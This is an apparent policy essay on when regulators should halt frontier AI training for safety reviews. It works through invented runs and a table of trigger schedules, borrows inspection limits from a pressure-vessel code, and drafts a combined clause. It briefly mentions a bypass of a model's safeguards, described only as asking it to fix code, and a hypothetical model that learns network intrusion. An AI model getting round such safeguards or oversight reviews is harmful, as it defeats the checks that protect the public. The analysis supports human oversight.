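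### What the pauses of 2026 prove, and who should hold the power

Holds lasting weeks are practical, despite the objection that a frontier developer cannot stop. In 2026, OpenAI paused twice, for two weeks and for 11 days, and Anthropic delayed for at least six weeks. Both companies stayed in business and among the leaders.

These pauses are weaker evidence about holds imposed by law, because the companies chose when to pause and when to resume, and acted after frightening incidents or while preparing for more powerful models. None of the pauses is known to have interrupted a large pretraining run halfway. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He objects to halting the whole field, and a two-week hold on one run is a much smaller demand. The hold would still hurt a company whose rivals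 didn't face the same rule, which is a reason to apply it to every large developer at once.

Critics of regulation worry more about the officials. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Others fear political abuse. Bullock grants that a supporter of safety rules might want weaker emergency powers if they distrusted the executive branch, because a president could use those powers against a company he disliked. The June shutdown gives some support to this fear. The administration blamed a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which in thezvi's account amounted to asking the model to fix code. He wrote that no developer could remove that ability without making the model useless for programming, and the models were still offline a week later.

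thezvi nevertheless wants a formal power to take a model down first and argue afterwards, with a quick challenge in court, because the government already does this without a proper procedure. For training runs, the law could limit such an order to 14 days unless a judge extended it. A mistaken order would then cost the developer in the example up to about $100 million in idle chips, plus the delay, and the law could provide compensation. An official who had to show a compute count and a missing review would also have less room for favouritism than one who had to judge whether a model was dangerous.

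## Four training runs tested against the possible rules

The rules differ most when a run does not go to plan. In each of these four invented runs, the developer declares a total of 10^26 FLOP before training starts:

- **Run A** ends at 10^26 FLOP, as declared.
- **Run B** stops at 2 × 10^25 FLOP because the developer thinks the model is good enough, and people start using it.
- **Run C** goes on to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
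- **Run D** pretrains to 10^26 FLOP. Five reinforcement-learning runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP follow, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. The developer declares no end for them, and the total comes to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Runs A, B and C consist only of pretraining. All four runs use the earlier cluster of 100,000 chips, which performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so A takes 29 days, B takes 6, C takes 87 and D takes 72.

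Two of the rules need more assumptions. For the outside estimate, the developer's last model used 4 × 10^25 FLOP a year ago, and fivefold growth gives a reference total of 2 × 10^26. For the loss levels, every run follows the earlier invented curve with a floor of 0.3, which reaches 0.84 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and 0.80 at 10^26. The table gives the timing of each review as a share of the run's actual total:

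| Review due | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 25% of the declared total | 25% | never | 8.3% | 10% |
| At 25% of the reference total | 50% | never | 17% | 20% |
| At 10^25 FLOP and each multiple of 2.5 | 10%, 25%, 62.5% | 50% | 3.3%, 8.3%, 21%, 52% | 4%, 10%, 25%, 62.5% |
| At a loss of 0.84 and again at 0.80 | 21%, 100% | never | 7%, 33% | 9%, 40% |
| Before each reinforcement-learning run and before first use | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40%, 52%, 64%, 76%, 88%, 100% |
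| Every 30 days | never | never | 35%, 69% | 41%, 83% |

Setting the review at a quarter of the declared total gives the intended result only in Run A. Run C is reviewed at 8.3% of its final compute and not again. The rule can fail in this way without a false declaration. Using the outside estimate works better for Runs C and D, but only because the estimate was too high and both runs happened to be long.

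Of these rules, only the fixed-multiple schedule gives every run a review before training ends. Run B still has no review between 10% and 25% of its total compute, because that window is from 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the first review comes at 10^25. With that starting point, the schedule guarantees a review in the window only for runs of at least 4 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the size of Run B. Starting at 4 × 10^24 would add a review at 20% of Run B and leave the later reviews where they are, but it would also add a review to every other run.

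In Run D, the schedule's last review comes near the end of the second of five reinforcement-learning runs, so the last three have no scheduled review. Stage reviews fill this gap. OpenAI's call for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues would cover all five. For the other three models, a stage review comes only when training is over.

A regulator cannot apply a loss limit from the compute count alone. It also has to choose the levels, the test text and the unit, and decide whether to measure the model as it stands or a copy trained with a decaying learning rate. Developers have no common standard for any of this. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI's proposal nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing to it. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders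 cannot verify OpenAI's scores. A regulator could, however, ask for access to the company's test text.

Sampling error can also affect whether a run is measured as reaching a level. Run B's final loss of about 0.842 misses the first level by 0.002, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.006 in the earlier example.

### How pressure-vessel inspectors combine two limits

The rules miss different runs, so a regulator could use several and require a review at whichever moment comes first. Engineers already do this with equipment whose lifetime they can only estimate. The *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code* from the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, covers steel vessels that hold liquids or gases under pressure. Corrosion slowly thins their walls. The 2006 edition limits the time between internal inspections to "one half the remaining life of the vessel or 10 years,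 whichever is less". The same limit applies when inspections done while the vessel is running replace internal ones.

Inspectors estimate the remaining life from the thickness of the wall:

remaining life = (measured thickness − required thickness) / corrosion rate

Suppose a wall is 12 mm thick, needs to be at least 9 mm, and loses 0.25 mm a year. It has 12 years left, so the next inspection is due within half that time, or 6 years. If the inspector had estimated the corrosion rate at 0.1 mm a year, the remaining life would be 30 years and half of it would be 15, so the 10-year limit would apply instead. The fixed limit reduces the harm a bad estimate can do, and a fixed compute limit would do the same for reviews scheduled from a declared total.

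When a new vessel's corrosion rate is unknown, the code also lets the inspector take the rate from similar vessels, the owner's experience or published data. If none of these provides a rate, the owner has to measure it after about 1,000 hours of service. If the assumed rate is wrong, the actual one replaces it. A change in the vessel's contents, operating pressure or temperature requires a new inspection interval, much as a new training stage would require a new review.

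The rule has an exception for owners who assess the risk of each vessel. Under the API's code, an engineer and an inspector can approve an interval longer than 10 years. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Vessels, Boilers and Pressure Relief Devices* is stricter. It requires petroleum producers to follow an earlier edition of the code or an alternative national code. A producer that uses the API's code can extend the interval for internal inspections to at most 15 years, and only if the state accepts its written programme in advance and again every three years.

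The code is still in use. NIST's *Pipeline Safety* (2025) records an August 2025 federal rule that lists the 2017 edition, and SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies* quotes the same "whichever is less" limit from an edition that appears to be later than the 2006 one.

Unlike an owner, who cannot decide how fast steel will corrode, a developer can decide to train for longer. A rule for training therefore also has to specify what happens when a run passes its declared total.

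### A combined clause

In plain words, such a rule might read:

*Before a run starts, the developer shall declare its total compute. Training shall stop for a safety review at the earliest of these moments:*

*(a) when the run has used a quarter of the declared total;*

*(b) when it has used 10^25 FLOP, and after that whenever it has used 2.5 times as much as at its last review;*

*(c) when the model reaches a loss or an ability that the regulator has specified;*

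*(d) before a new stage, which includes each reinforcement-learning run and the first use of the model for anything except tests.*

*When the model passes, training may continue until the next of these moments. Training shall not go beyond the declared total until the model passes a fresh review and the developer declares a new total. If the developer gives no total, it counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP for a new run, or twice the compute already used for a run in progress.*

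Part (a) suits Run A because it gives reviewers a date to plan for. It would also have suited Run B if the developer had expected to stop early. A declaration of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have put the review at 5 × 10^24, inside the window the fixed schedule misses. In Run B as it happened, part (b) provides the only review before training ends. Part (d) adds another before people use the model.

The ceiling is meant for Run C. At 10^26 FLOP, a third of the way through the run, the developer has to stop and declare a new total. If it declares 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the run has already passed the 25% mark, so the fresh review replaces the one due at that point. The next review comes at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP under part (b).

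Run D is the reason for the stage reviews and the default. The developer gives no new total when reinforcement learning begins, so the default sets the total at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer can avoid the default by declaring a new total.

Part (c) covers a different version of Run D, in which the model learns to break into computer networks soon after one of the reinforcement-learning runs begins. Without regular ability tests, nobody would have to review the model until the next stage. In pretraining, a loss level can similarly trigger a review when a new method makes a model stronger than its compute suggests. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that interpreting shared safety standards will inevitably require some judgement. A regulator can reduce disputes by choosing the tests and passing scores before the run starts.

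### Too many reviews

Nobody has set levels for part (c), so the clause is easiest to test without that part. Reviews fall at 10%, 25%, 62.5% and 100% of Run A, and at 50% and 100% of Run B. Run C has six reviews, at 3.3%, 8.3%, 21%, 33%, 83% and 100%. Run D has ten, at 4%, 10%, 25%, 40%, 52%, 64%, 76%, 80%, 88% and 100%.

That is too many reviews. If each review before the end pauses training for two weeks, Run D is paused for 126 days and trains for 72. Even Run A is paused for 42 days and trains for 29. Much less review than this already delays developers. IT之家 reports that OpenAI acknowledges its own safety-case process slows releases.

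Most of these reviews could be short, like the lighter evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. Under the combined clause, reviewers could use a few days of automated tests, without a hold, if the run has used less compute than the developer's last fully reviewed model or if a new stage repeats the methods and tools of one that reviewers have already examined. Worrying results would lead to a full review. After the first full review, the multiple of 2.5 would be measured from the most recent one.

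With the last model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, Run D would then have full reviews during training only at 25% and 40%, unless the default total added one at 80%. The holds would take 28 days. Run A would have a single hold, at 62.5%. This gives up some protection, because Run A would have only the short tests between 10% and 25%. Those tests may be enough if the new model resembles the old one at the same compute, but they matter a lot if the developer has found better methods.

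### Triggers that coincide

Some triggers coincide, so one review satisfies both. A quarter of the declared total is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the second amount on the fixed schedule. At 10^26 FLOP, Run D reaches its declared total just as reinforcement learning is about to begin.

Reviews that nearly coincide are more of a nuisance. Run D has a stage review at 76% and reaches its default total at 80%, three days of training later. The clause could let a full review cover any compute trigger that falls due before the run's compute has grown by 10%, and let the short tests at a repeated stage do the same for a default total. Run D would then not need the review at 80%. This allowance should not extend to part (c), because the previous review did not cover the new ability.

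Part (c) also gives no warning, so the developer may learn in the morning that it has to stop that day. IT之家 reports that a system at OpenAI can halt further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of a command, so stopping quickly is possible, at least for the models that generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Finding reviewers at a few hours' notice is harder, so the regulator would have to keep some available.

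### The burden on small developers

As written, the clause applies to every developer. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's worked example used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and its developer would have had to stop for a review at 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. The clause therefore needs a minimum compute threshold. For example, it could cover only runs that a developer declares at 10^25 FLOP or more, or that reach that amount.

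At Heim and Koessler's price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which a fairly small company could afford. The people who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A July 2025 policy brief from interface, a think tank, estimated that the 10^25 threshold would capture about 33 models. These figures are closer than they look because one provider can have several models, but the number of companies above a fixed threshold will grow as compute gets cheaper.

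Raising the minimum and the first fixed review to 5 × 10^25 FLOP would spare many of them, but it would also leave Run B with no review during training. The run as it actually happened would end before the first fixed review, and if its developer had honestly declared 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the clause would not cover it at all. A regulator that cares about models of B's size has to accept some burden on the companies that train them.

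If the developer of Run D publishes the model's weights and a small firm fine-tunes them with 10^23 FLOP, the firm must undergo a full review, because the count includes the inherited compute and fine-tuning is a new stage. The clause could exempt stages that add less than 1% to the compute of a model that has already passed review. For Run D, that limit is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or less than $2 million of chip time. Ability tests should still apply, because a little training can undo a model's safeguards.

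### Training that never ends

Suppose Run D continues after the fifth reinforcement-learning run. The developer mixes old and new tasks, keeps training on the same cluster and gives its staff updated weights every morning. No new stage begins, and the developer can declare a new total of 10^28 FLOP, which it will not reach for years.

Part (b) still triggers reviews, but at longer and longer intervals. After a review at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the next comes at 6.25 × 10^26, about 109 days later. The one after that comes another 271 days later, and the following interval is nearly two years. These gaps are no larger than before as a share of the run, but two years is far too long for people using a model that changes every day.

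The pressure-vessel code includes a limit in calendar time, which the clause lacks. The clause could require a full review 90 days after the last one if no other trigger came first. This change would not affect Run D during its original 72 days. If the run continued indefinitely on the same cluster, the developer could add at most about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP between full reviews, and reviewers would examine a frozen copy each time.
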